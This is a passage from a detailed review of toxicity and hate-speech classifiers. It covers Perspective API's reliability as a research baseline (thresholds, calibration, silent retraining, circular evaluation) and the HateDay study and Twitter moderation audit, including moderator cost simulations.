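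Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of research papers, followed up some citations, and found 241 papers that used or studied the service:

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline in research on detecting toxicity or hate speech | 83 |
| Evaluating the output of language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering text used to train language models | 29 |
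| Criticism of the service itself | 18 |

The categories are somewhat rough. As a check, the researchers had a language model sort the same papers, and it chose the same use for about 80% of them. The total is also probably too low. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1,400 documents on Google Scholar mentioned the service by January 2024, although many of those may not have used it.

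A new classifier looks better than it should if Perspective API is a poor baseline. When researchers use the API as a measuring instrument, its errors may make their findings wrong, whether those findings concern political debate or the safety of a language model.

### Toxicity, incivility and hate speech

Perspective API's main score is for toxicity, so testing that score on a hate speech dataset puts it at a disadvantage. Insults that attack no protected group should get high toxicity scores, but they count as false positives under the dataset's labels. A classifier fine-tuned on the dataset has learned not to flag them. The identity attack score is a closer match, but Jigsaw defines it in only one sentence.

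Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services on four datasets in 2024. To make the comparison fairer, they chose the categories from each service that best matched each dataset and used the highest score among them. These are the AUROC results for three of the services:

| Dataset | Perspective API | Amazon Comprehend | OpenAI moderation |
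|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.972 | 0.974 | 0.869 |
| ToxiGen | 0.829 | 0.792 | 0.872 |
| SBIC | 0.739 | 0.727 | 0.811 |
| HateXplain | 0.702 | 0.751 | 0.873 |

Jigsaw itself released Civil Comments, and its documentation reports similar results, between 0.97 and 0.99. Perspective API did much worse on the other datasets. Part of the drop may be due to harder posts in those datasets, since the researchers used only Civil Comments posts on which all annotators agreed. But OpenAI's service did about as well on HateXplain as on Civil Comments, so difficulty can't explain the whole drop. Perspective API probably fits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity better than other researchers' ideas of hate speech. Jigsaw may also have trained the model on some of the Civil Comments posts, but it has not fully documented the training data.

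The mismatch can be worse when researchers study something further from toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bryan Gervais, Connor Dye and Amber Chin, who compared Perspective API's scores with human judgements of incivility in congressional tweets. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. A threshold low enough to flag every tweet would have scored higher than that if more than 20% of the tweets were uncivil, so the share was at most about 20%. If it was close to 20%, the API did no better than flagging everything. If it was 2%, flagging everything would score only 0.04, and the API's scores would contain some useful information. In either case, no threshold made the API a good detector of incivility. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, had already found it inadequate for measuring incivility in the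 news.

Jigsaw has defined toxicity inconsistently. Its public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, but its instructions let annotators apply the label if a comment met either condition. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media, which suggests that toxicity can keep people engaged. This is limited evidence against the definition, because a toxic comment can drive someone out of one discussion without making them stop scrolling.

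### What a score means

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 80% of comments scored 0.8 are toxic. In a passage of its documentation quoted by a user on GitHub, Jigsaw interprets the score slightly differently, saying that 8 out of 10 people would find such a comment toxic. Neither interpretation holds in general. According to release notes from 2017, Jigsaw normalises the scores to a dataset in which half the comments are toxic, but toxic comments are much rarer than that on most platforms.

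Suppose the scores were perfectly calibrated on the balanced dataset, and toxic and harmless comments on a platform looked just like those in it. If a share p of the platform's comments is toxic, Bayes' rule gives the proportion of comments with score s that are toxic:

Toxic share at score s = s × p / (s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p))

When 10% of all comments are toxic (p = 0.1), only 10% of comments scoring 0.5 are toxic, compared with 21% of those scoring 0.7 and 50% of those scoring 0.9.

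Real comments don't follow the formula exactly, but measurements confirm that the scores are too high. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) had crowd workers label 3,460 comments on news stories from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Fewer than half of the comments with a score of 0.5 were toxic by majority vote. The share was higher on YouTube than on the other two platforms, so a correction worked out for one platform may be wrong for another.

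The same problem occurs between languages. Nogara and colleagues machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English, and the German versions typically scored 0.085 higher. At a threshold of 0.7, a platform would remove about ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation. The researchers found a similar gap when they translated Italian tweets into German and English, which suggests that the difference doesn't arise only because translation softens the original tweets. A multilingual benchmark with one threshold for every language would therefore misrepresent how well the API can separate toxic from harmless German posts.

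Normalisation raises or lowers scores without changing how the posts rank, so it can distort comparisons based on F1 at a fixed threshold but not those based on AUROC or average precision.

### A gain that comes from the threshold

Thresholds for treating text as toxic based on its Perspective score vary widely. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for language models, used 0.5, while Jigsaw recommended 0.7. The Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, which news sites can use to screen reader comments, rejects those above 0.8 by default. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) tested every attribute and threshold on 16,000 labelled comments. It used a severe toxicity score of 0.9, the only combination with a precision of 0.75, although this threshold would miss many toxic comments.

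The threshold with the best F1 isn't necessarily sensible either. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) looked for the single threshold that gave the best F1 on people's own toxicity ratings. Every value from 0.18 to 0.49 did equally well, with a precision of 0.35 and an accuracy of 0.37, which together imply that the API was flagging nearly every comment. With a separate threshold for each person, the median threshold was 0.61 and average accuracy rose to 0.68.

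The choice of threshold can also create a false improvement. In a hypothetical study, a team compares its new classifier with the API. It has 1,000 development posts and 1,000 test posts, each with 200 hateful posts. On the development posts, the two systems have these F1 scores for the hateful class:

| Threshold | New classifier | API |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
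| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

The team picks 0.3 for its own classifier but leaves the API at 0.5. The first two rows below are the test results it would publish, and the last shows the API with its threshold chosen in the same way:

| System | Threshold | Hateful posts flagged | Other posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier, tuned | 0.3 | 148 | 52 | 0.74 |
| API, not tuned | 0.5 | 178 | 204 | 0.61 |
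| API, tuned | 0.7 | 149 | 53 | 0.74 |

The published 13-point gain disappeared once the team tuned both thresholds on the same development posts. The two systems separated hateful posts from the rest equally well, but the API gave higher scores overall.

*PIT-GCL* (2026), a paper on predicting interactions between proteins, measured this effect. Its new model led one competitor by 0.37 in F1 when both used a threshold of 0.5, and by 0.18 when the researchers chose each model's threshold on validation data. The new model's F1 barely changed, so the lead shrank because the competitor had needed a different threshold.

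The audit by Hartmann and colleagues contains a similar case for hate speech. On ToxiGen, Perspective API ranked texts better than Amazon's service (AUROC of 0.829 against 0.792) but had a much lower macro F1 (0.555 against 0.689). It wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts but missed 75.4% of toxic ones, while Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.2% and missed 51.9%. A lower threshold for Perspective API would have caught more toxic texts but also raised more false alarms, and might well have reversed the F1 ranking.

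Unequal tuning can favour the API too. *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety* (2023) compared Perspective API with GPT-3.5 on a hand-labelled sample of replies. It tested a series of thresholds for two of the API's attributes and reported the best accuracy, 0.95, on the same sample used to choose the threshold.

### Retraining without version numbers

Jigsaw retrained Perspective API repeatedly without giving each version a public number. It announced some changes in an online group but said it could not notify users of every update. Wu and Resnick noticed that many of the comments they were scoring suddenly began to receive much lower toxicity scores in May 2022. They treated the API before and after the change as two different classifiers.

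*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how much changes to Perspective API affect its scores. It used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages that researchers give to language models to test whether the models produce toxic continuations. The dataset's creators had published a Perspective API score for each opening in 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts in February 2023, the number labelled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report a 49% reduction, although these counts give 46%. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way.

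They also rescored text generated by the 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark. Its maintainers had scored each model's text when they added the model, so the ranking mixed results from different versions of the API. Rescoring changed the main toxicity measure for 13 models and produced 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place, where first is the least toxic, based on the same text.

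The changes in rank exaggerate the effect somewhat. The toxic share of text-curie-001's output fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, but the models' results were so close together that it overtook twelve of them. Results for the least toxic models hardly changed. But the benchmark had been public for only about six months, and Pozzobon and colleagues found larger shifts in some of the research papers they checked. Output from UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a worst-case toxicity score of 33.2% at publication. The same text scored 23.6% a few months later.

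The UDDIA paper had also copied the results for competing methods from an older paper. After rescoring everything, Pozzobon and colleagues found that UDDIA compared less favourably with those methods than the published figures suggested. The same can happen in hate speech detection if a team copies the API's F1 from an earlier paper and compares it with a new result. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish the date of scoring and to rescore all the texts they compare, though rescoring will be impossible from January 2027.

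### One tool as labeller, filter and judge

Some researchers used Perspective API to label training data and then to evaluate the models trained on it. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation. A model that copies the API's mistakes scores well because the test counts those mistakes as correct.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comments, people consider 100 toxic. The API flags 80 of these and also 60 harmless comments. One classifier, trained on the API's labels, reproduces its decisions exactly. Another makes the same decisions, except that it has learned not to flag 30 of the 60 harmless comments.

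| Classifier | Toxic comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | F1 against people's labels | F1 against the API's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 80 | 60 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Corrected copy | 80 | 30 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

The corrected classifier is better by human judgement but scores 12 points lower when the API's outputs are used as the reference labels, so a team that chose its model by this test would pick the wrong one.

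Google and DeepMind have reported using the API to filter toxic text out of the data on which they train language models. Because the API too often flags harmless posts that name an identity or use African American English, the filter removes a larger share of such text than of other text, leaving the model fewer examples of it to learn from. Researchers who then use the API to check the model's output will not discover this loss, because the API measures only how toxic the output is.

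The evidence for each step is stronger than the evidence for the whole loop. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how much errors build up from one step to the next. They recommend against using the same tool to label the training data and evaluate the result, because labels from people, or at least from an unrelated classifier, would break the loop.

### The case for the API

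Researchers had good reasons to use Perspective API despite these problems. It was free, supported 18 languages and returned a score in about a tenth of a second. A social scientist could score millions of posts without training a model or exposing annotators to abusive content.

Jigsaw also documented Perspective API unusually well for a commercial service, publishing model descriptions, training datasets, guidance on thresholds and examples of the model's bias. In their audit, Hartmann and colleagues found that the other four services offered much less guidance on thresholds. The later review adds that this openness makes Perspective API look worse than its competitors, because outsiders have had more chance to find its faults.

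Perspective API's performance was often respectable too. It did better than academic models on randomly sampled tweets, though all of them did badly. In the 2025 audit, researchers read a sample of each service's false alarms to find the causes. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 6% of the sample for Perspective API and between 15% and 27% for the other services. On HateCheck, Perspective API had fewer weaknesses than the academic models but did not beat them on every test. According to VentureBeat, it correctly classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of texts that quote or mention hate speech to object to it. Both of Röttger and colleagues' BERT models did better when the text quoted hate speech.

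Perspective API was a reasonable second baseline if a team chose a suitable attribute, tuned the threshold and recorded the date of its queries. Beating the API at an untuned threshold of 0.5 was much weaker evidence of progress.

### Replacements

Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Researchers can download and keep a copy, which solves the problem of silent retraining. However, its developers trained it on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so it measures much the same kind of toxicity as Perspective API. It covers seven languages, and its developers warn that it tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. It is a good choice for continuing research on toxicity in those languages, but as a baseline for hate speech it has the same problem as Perspective API, because toxicity and hate speech are different categories.

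OpenAI's moderation endpoint is also free, and it did better than Perspective API on three of the four datasets in the 2025 audit. Those tests are from 2024, and OpenAI has since changed the service. Its thirteen categories are fixed, and users call the model by a name ending in "latest", so OpenAI can replace the model behind that name at any time. A researcher who switches to it gets a newer model but still depends on a single company.

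Open-weight guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models trained to check text against a written policy. Researchers can give these models a dataset's own definition of hate speech, which partly solves the mismatch between toxicity and hate speech. They can also keep a fixed copy of the model. But changing the policy's wording can change the result, so another team can repeat the test only if the researchers publish the exact instructions, model version and settings.

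Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier is both reproducible and clear about what it measures. I think this criticism is right about the tools as their makers supply them. But in a single study, a saved copy of a guard model with a published policy and a threshold tuned on development data would meet most of the requirements for a fair baseline. It would not give social scientists a common scale, because each team could write a different policy.

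No replacement's scores are interchangeable with Perspective API's. In *Perspective API alternative*, the company Moderation API tells customers to reuse their existing thresholds because both services return scores from 0 to 1. But a score of 0.7 may mean different things in the two services, so a website that follows this advice could suddenly remove far more or far fewer comments. The company also offers to check the new scores against a customer's past data, which is safer.

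In the long term, Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to build and run their own shared tools, with numbered versions, separate tests for each language and funding from several institutions. They cite Dynabench, a testing platform that Meta handed to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. They have also asked Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines. They do not estimate what a shared replacement would cost, and they acknowledge that research grants usually end long before such a tool stops needing maintenance.

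### The archive of 5.9 million scores

To preserve some of the old service's output, Hartmann and colleagues sent it the texts from 77 public datasets between 22 May and 28 August 2026. It returned scores for 5,897,618 of the 6,162,826 records, or 95.7%. Most of the failures were in languages it does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Their archive contains six attribute scores for each text and the time of each request. It covers many of the standard hate speech datasets, including Davidson and colleagues' tweets, HateXplain, HateCheck and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus.

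Because the archive contains scores instead of yes-or-no labels, future researchers can still choose a threshold on development posts and apply it to test posts, calculate average precision, or compare attributes. Perspective API will remain usable as a baseline for these datasets, and every team will compare its classifier with the same scores.

The archive has no scores for new posts or reworded versions of old ones, so researchers can't use it to test how the API responds to a different dialect or identity word. They also can't use it to recover the model versions behind papers from 2019 or 2022. The archived scores may not all come from one version, since Jigsaw could have updated the model during the three months of scoring. The archive omits the texts to protect privacy and respect the datasets' licences. Researchers have to get them from the original sources, and some social media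 posts may no longer be available.

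## A full day of Twitter: testing classifiers on a representative sample

Almost every score so far comes from posts that researchers selected because they were likely to be hateful, or that people wrote specifically for a dataset. For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues drew tweets at random from everything posted on 21 September 2022, so hate was as rare in the test as it was on the platform. Publicly available classifiers did very badly on it. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample from the same day to audit Twitter. They measured how much hate speech disappeared from the platform, and simulated how much more human moderators could have removed with a classifier's help.

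### Drawing the sample

The tweets come from TwitterDay, a collection of about 375 million public tweets by 40 million users. Other researchers built it by downloading each tweet roughly ten minutes after it appeared. Tonneau and colleagues dropped the retweets and took 20,000 random tweets in each of eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They took another 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), for a total of 240,000.

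Three annotators per sample, trained on a detailed rulebook, labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and each tweet received the majority label. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but agreement was easier to reach because nearly all the tweets were neutral.

Random samples contain few hateful tweets, which makes scores for a single country or language imprecise. The 20,000 Kenyan tweets, for example, included only 31 hateful ones. The country samples are also less representative than the language samples, because the researchers could infer a location for only about a quarter of users.

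### Scores on random tweets

The researchers compared the models' performance on HateDay with that on two ordinary kinds of test, a pool of existing academic datasets for each language or country and the short functional tests in HateCheck. Averaged over all models, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay.

These three numbers have very different baselines. A random ordering would score about 69% on the English HateCheck and about 0.7% on HateDay. A score of 9.4% is therefore far above chance, and the drop from 87.2% doesn't mean that the models can no longer recognise hate. But a moderator who relied on the benchmark scores would badly underestimate how many false alarms to expect.

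The benchmarks were also poor guides to which model to choose. These are the average precision scores for English, with 95% confidence intervals for HateDay:

| Model | Academic datasets | HateCheck | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 52.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% ± 3.5 |
| BERTweet classifier | 38.2% | 82.2% | 9.0% ± 3.9 |
| DeHateBERT | 48.7% | 75.0% | 7.2% ± 4.4 |
| RoBERTa trained on the dynamic dataset | 55.3% | 98.7% | 4.2% ± 2.2 |
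| BERT trained on HateXplain | 47.2% | 74.3% | 2.5% ± 1.0 |
| IMSyPP classifier | 21.7% | 65.9% | 0.6% ± 0.2 |

(The paper's summary table gives 58.9% for Perspective API on the academic datasets.)

The RoBERTa model comes from the project in which annotators wrote texts to fool a classifier. It was nearly perfect on HateCheck and had the best detailed score on the academic datasets, but it came fourth on random tweets. Its interval lies entirely below Perspective API's but overlaps those of the second and third models, so its exact rank is uncertain. Even so, it led the BERTweet classifier by 16 points on HateCheck but showed no visible advantage over it on random tweets.

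Results also varied by language. For each language, the table shows average precision on HateDay for two language models, the best open-source classifier and Perspective API, scored with its identity attack attribute:

| Language | Llama 3.1 | Aya 23 | Best open-source classifier | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 7.3% | 5.3% | 16.0% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 7.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 34.1% |
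| German | 5.8% | 5.9% | 19.3% | 18.8% |
| Portuguese | 2.2% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | 2.5% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 1.2% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| English | 4.6% | 3.5% | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| Turkish | 2.9% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 6.5% |

Tonneau and colleagues report that the best models averaged 23.1% for European languages and 9.3% for the others. French and Spanish account for much of that gap. The models did no better in English than in Arabic or Indonesian, even though English has by far the most training data.

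Some of the differences between places reflect how common hate was. Perspective API's average precision was 42.9% on Indian tweets and 12.3% on American ones, but hate was also more common in the Indian sample (1.7% of tweets, against 0.5%). In both samples, average precision was about 25 times the hateful share. This ratio is crude, since average precision can't exceed 100%, but it suggests that Perspective API was not much better at recognising hate in Indian tweets than in American ones.

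The two language models have only 8 billion parameters each and date from 2024, so their low scores are weak evidence of how larger or newer models would perform. The test also put them at a disadvantage. The researchers asked each model whether a post was "hateful" without defining the word. They asked three times per tweet and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score, so a tweet could get only one of four scores (0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1). Average precision rewards fine ranking, which isn't possible when thousands of tweets share four scores.

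### Sources of error

No model achieved both precision and recall above 50% in any of the twelve samples. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.47, for India.

Precision is low mainly because hateful tweets are rare. The non-hateful tweets that classifiers flag by mistake are often offensive, and offensive tweets use many of the same words as hateful ones. They were 2.5 times as common as hateful tweets in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. On average, offensive tweets made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. In five samples, including the English and American ones, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking.

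Many of the neutral tweets with high scores quoted or mentioned hate speech. One asked whether a political scientist had really called Ukrainians "subhumans". Tonneau and colleagues ran into the same problem in the later audit, when they searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that openly call for killing Jews, Muslims or Black people. Only five of the 90 matches were real calls for violence, so a keyword filter using those phrases would have been wrong about 94% of the tweets it flagged.

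Other high-scoring tweets lacked context. One reply to another user read "illegal migrants, they say it themselves", which could be an attack or a summary of a news story. The tweet alone didn't contain enough information for annotators or a classifier to distinguish the two.

Tonneau and colleagues examined the hateful tweets that models missed, meaning those outside the top 1% of scores. Attacks on political groups were over-represented among these tweets in ten of the twelve samples, and attacks based on gender in seven. Attacks based on religion and race were usually under-represented. Academic datasets, by contrast, cover religion more than its share of real hate would justify and rarely cover politics.

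Detection performance tended to be higher on HateDay samples whose targets more closely matched those in academic datasets, with a correlation of 0.76. The amount of labelled data did not correlate significantly with performance. This agrees with the evidence from training sets of equal size that composition can matter more than quantity. But the 0.76 correlation is based on twelve samples and doesn't adjust for prevalence, which may partly explain the high score for India.

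### Two figures for prevalence

In HateDay, an average of 0.7% of tweets were hateful. In the audit, the figure was 0.29% (0.42% in an earlier version), although both used tweets from the same day and annotation teams with the same structure. Neither paper explains the gap, but their details suggest a reason.

HateDay's 0.7% average covers all twelve samples (eight languages and four countries, including India), while the audit's 0.29% covers only the eight languages. This makes almost no difference, because the four countries in HateDay also average just under 0.7%, and adding the countries to the audit leaves its average at 0.29%.

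The definitions differ much more. HateDay counts attacks on political groups as hate speech. The audit follows Twitter's policy at the time, which protected people by race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation, but not by political opinion. In an extra check, the audit's first author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful and corrected the label where necessary.

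| Sample | Hateful share in HateDay | Hateful share in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 0.56% |
| German | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| United States | 0.5% | 0.17% |
| English | 0.4% | 0.19% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 0.17% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 0.20% |

Hate aimed at political groups accounts for most of the gap in German. It made up 66% of German hate in HateDay, and leaving those tweets out would reduce the share of hateful tweets from 1.0% to about 0.34%, not far from the audit's 0.25%.

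It can't explain the gap in India. There, 41% of the hate in HateDay was religious, or 0.7% of all tweets. That is more than the audit found for all kinds of hate combined, even though Twitter's policy also protected religion. The reviewer must have applied a stricter standard to these tweets than the annotators had. The review also added "hateful" labels that a simple majority vote would not have. Of the 423 hateful tweets for which the audit reports individual votes, 169 had only one vote for "hateful".

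The 0.7% figure uses a broader definition of hate speech, and the 0.29% figure uses Twitter's own rules as one person interpreted them, so neither is the true prevalence of hate speech on Twitter. At 0.29%, a user who reads 200 tweets a day in order of posting would see roughly one hateful tweet every two days.

### How much Twitter removed

For the audit, Tonneau and colleagues labelled 540,000 tweets. Each of the twelve samples has 30,000 random tweets and 15,000 chosen with probability proportional to their early engagement (the likes, replies, retweets and quotes received within about ten minutes). In February 2023, five months after the tweets appeared, the researchers checked which were still available.

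Of the 706 hateful tweets in the random language samples, 144 (20.4%) were no longer online. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted 8.6% of the 706. The other 11.8% had been deleted individually, and the data doesn't show whether Twitter or the user deleted them. Twitter's removal rate was therefore between 8.6% and 20.4%.

Tweets disappear for many reasons, so the comparison with neutral tweets is more informative. Hateful tweets disappeared 2.6 percentage points more often than comparable neutral ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 5.6. With more controls, the difference fell to almost zero. The difference from neutral tweets was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Twitter could evidently remove material at scale, and it removed scams and adult content far more often than hateful tweets.

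The audit's claim that Twitter didn't treat violent hate more severely has weaker support. Twelve of the 60 violent tweets were no longer online, the same share as for hate speech generally, but with so few tweets the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 15 percentage points or more.

In the final figures, only 16% of hateful German tweets had gone, compared with 26% in English, even though Germany had a law with fines of up to 50 million euros for platforms that systematically failed to remove illegal content. These figures don't support Tonneau's suggestion in a 2025 seminar, summarised in Hertie School's *Human-AI collaboration could improve the protection of social media users* (2025), that removal rates were higher in countries with strong regulation, such as Germany.

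Elon Musk bought Twitter about a month after the tweets appeared, so two managements share responsibility for the low removal rate. The researchers attribute it mainly to the earlier one, since moderators usually act within weeks. Later evidence suggests that the problem was not limited to that period. An EU-wide study for the World Jewish Congress found that 81% of antisemitic content stayed online, according to Israel National News' *WJC study* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging* gives removal rates of about 19% for reported posts and 18% for the rest, so reporting a post made little difference.

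### Perspective API and GPT-5.1 under Twitter's definition

The new labels changed which classifiers did best. In HateDay, a model built for Nigerian Twitter had an average precision of 30.9% on Nigerian tweets, against 8.6% for Perspective API. In the audit, Perspective API came first in Nigeria with 5%. The HateDay guidelines drew partly on the definition behind the Nigerian model, so the match between its training labels and the test labels probably explains much of its lead. With only 51 hateful Nigerian tweets in the audit, a few changed labels could also have reversed the order.

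Perspective API had the highest average precision in every sample except the American one. Its scores in the eight languages ranged from 2% for Turkish, which it doesn't officially support, to 31% for French. The average was 15%, compared with 18% in HateDay. Since the hateful share had fallen by more than half, the average would probably have dropped further if the service had ranked attacks on protected groups and attacks on political groups equally well. It seems to recognise attacks on protected groups better, which is what its developers designed the identity attack score to do.

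Tonneau and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, which is far more capable than the two small models in HateDay. It found most of the hateful tweets, but only by flagging a very large number of others. Hateful tweets are so rare that a classifier needs an extremely low false positive rate. If 0.29% of tweets are hateful and a classifier catches 80% of them, it can wrongly flag at most one in 430 of the other tweets for half of its flags to be right.

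The prompt may have made this harder. Its definition of hate speech included "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group and praise for hateful leaders, while the annotators' definition required a direct attack or the promotion of violence. Some of the model's false positives may therefore fit the prompt's definition but not the annotators'. The researchers also asked only for a yes or a no, so they couldn't raise the threshold or test how well the model ranks tweets. The result shows that GPT-5.1 with this prompt was unsuitable for automatic removal, but it doesn't establish the best precision that a language model can reach.

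### A poor classifier can still rank well

The best supervised models, which are trained on labelled examples, placed half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. Because hate is rare, the models could do this and still have an average precision of only 15%.

At the audit's prevalence, 290 of every 100,000 tweets would be hateful. If half of these are among the 3,200 highest-scoring tweets (the top 3.2%), that group contains 145 hateful tweets and 3,055 that are not. Removing the whole group would delete about 21 permitted tweets for every hateful one, too many for a platform to justify. The same group is very useful to a moderator choosing what to read, because one tweet in 22 is hateful, compared with one in 345 in a random selection. The moderator would find hateful tweets about 16 times as fast.

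HateDay includes a formula for the share of all tweets that people would have to review:

Share reviewed = recall × prevalence / precision

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.0029 / 0.045, or 3.2%. The share of tweets that must be reviewed rises steeply with recall, because the remaining hateful tweets rank lower, among more and more harmless ones. Tonneau and colleagues found that reviewing 1% of tweets would catch 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples. Catching over 80% would require reviewing at least 10%, which in English alone meant 5.1 million tweets a day.

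### Simulating human review

The audit reduces this workload by concentrating on tweets that people are likely to see. Two thirds of the hateful tweets had received no engagement at all after ten minutes, while the most popular 11% accounted for 80% of all engagement with hate. In the simulation, each tweet's place in the queue depends on the classifier's score h and its early engagement e:

Priority = h × log(1 + e)

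A tweet with a score of 0.9 and three interactions has a priority of 1.25. One with a score of 0.4 and 50 interactions has a priority of 1.57, so moderators read it first. A tweet with no interactions has a priority of zero, regardless of its score.

Moderators then work down the queue. If M of them each read r tweets an hour for t hours a day, and k people review every tweet, they get through

Tweets reviewed per day = M × r × t / k

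Tonneau and colleagues assumed 100 tweets an hour, eight hours a day and three reviewers per tweet, so each moderator position adds 267 tweets a day. They set pay at $20 an hour in English and adjusted it for local prices, down to $4.53 in Arabic. The table shows how many positions the eight languages would need, and the cost as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion:

| Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour | To avoid 80% of engagement with hate | To review 80% of hateful tweets |
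|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 21,665 positions, 7.9% | 26,654 positions, 16.6% |
| 3 | 200 | 10,832 positions, 4.0% | 13,327 positions, 8.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 7,222 positions, 2.6% | 8,885 positions, 5.5% |
| 1 | 200 | 3,611 positions, 1.3% | 4,442 positions, 2.8% |

In the 2025 seminar, Tonneau described the necessary workforce as "relatively small", which is hard to reconcile with the first row. But platforms often use a single reviewer, so the third row may be closer to actual practice.

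The researchers also estimated how much engagement with hate the existing moderators could have prevented. They used the moderator numbers that X, formerly Twitter, reported for late 2023 and assumed that 31% of these moderators dealt with hate speech. The average across six languages was 24.5%. Nearly all of the prevented engagement would have been in English, French and German, with almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

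Several assumptions make the system look better than it would be. The simulated reviewers never make mistakes, although the audit's annotators reached a kappa of only 0.50. At the baseline, moderators would read about 5.8 million tweets a day, almost all of them permitted. If panels wrongly judged 1% of the permitted tweets to be hateful, they would remove more than 50,000 of them daily. The costs also leave out management, training, offices and psychological support for moderators.

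The simulation also uses early engagement twice. It ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes, then counts that same engagement as avoided when a moderator removes the tweet, although it would already have happened. The estimate is valid only if the tweets that are popular after ten minutes receive the same share of later engagement as of early engagement. They probably receive a good deal of it, but testing the ranking on the same data used to build it makes it look better.

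The results for individual languages are also unstable. Avoiding 80% of engagement with hateful tweets should cost less than reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets, but in German it costs $20.7 million (95% interval $8 million to $30 million), compared with $13.6 million.

Anyone building the system now would also need another classifier, because the simulation uses Perspective API's scores in all eight languages and Jigsaw is about to close the service. In HateDay, the best open-source models ranked tweets worse than Perspective did in every language except German.

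### One day, one platform, text only

The data come from a single day, and the news on another day might bring more hate or different targets. The finding that classifiers do badly on random tweets should still hold on other days, because it depends mostly on hate being rare, and hate was rare in all twelve samples. The rankings of languages and models are much less certain, and the cost estimates are less certain still, since a few very popular hateful tweets can change them.

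Both studies cover only text, so they miss hateful images and videos. They may also miss tweets that Twitter deleted within minutes of posting, although the five explicit calls for violence that were still online suggest that Twitter didn't delete many that quickly.

Twitter, now X, also has different owners and rules, and outsiders can't easily repeat the study. Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* points out that external researchers can count hateful posts but not how often people see them, because X has never shared that data. The audit had to use engagement as a substitute for views.

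Finally, the labels are prescriptive, so they don't show how many users would find a tweet hateful. Someone who thinks Twitter's policy is too narrow or too broad could reasonably reject the audit's figures for prevalence and removal rate.

### Money or technology

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate resources rather than because of the limits of detection. Their best evidence is the removal of scams and adult content, and the finding that a modest number of German moderators could prevent most engagement with hateful tweets. But scams may be easier to detect, because spammers behave in recognisable ways across many posts, and Twitter dealt with them mostly by suspending accounts. The gap in removal between scams and hate shrank by only about a quarter when the researchers controlled for account features, including signs of automation,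 but a platform has many more signals than they did.

The comparison with fines is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. An earlier version put the cost of avoiding 80% of engagement at 2.9% of revenue, well below the maximum fines under EU law (6%) and British law (10%). The revised figure of 7.9% is above the EU maximum, and below the British one in only 82% of the researchers' simulated resamples. The researchers reply that no single regulator covers all eight languages, and that moderating French and German would cost 0.8% of revenue, and English 1.3%. That is a fair point, but a company weighs the fine it expects, not the maximum. The EU's first fine under its Digital Services Act, imposed on X in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, was 120 million euros.

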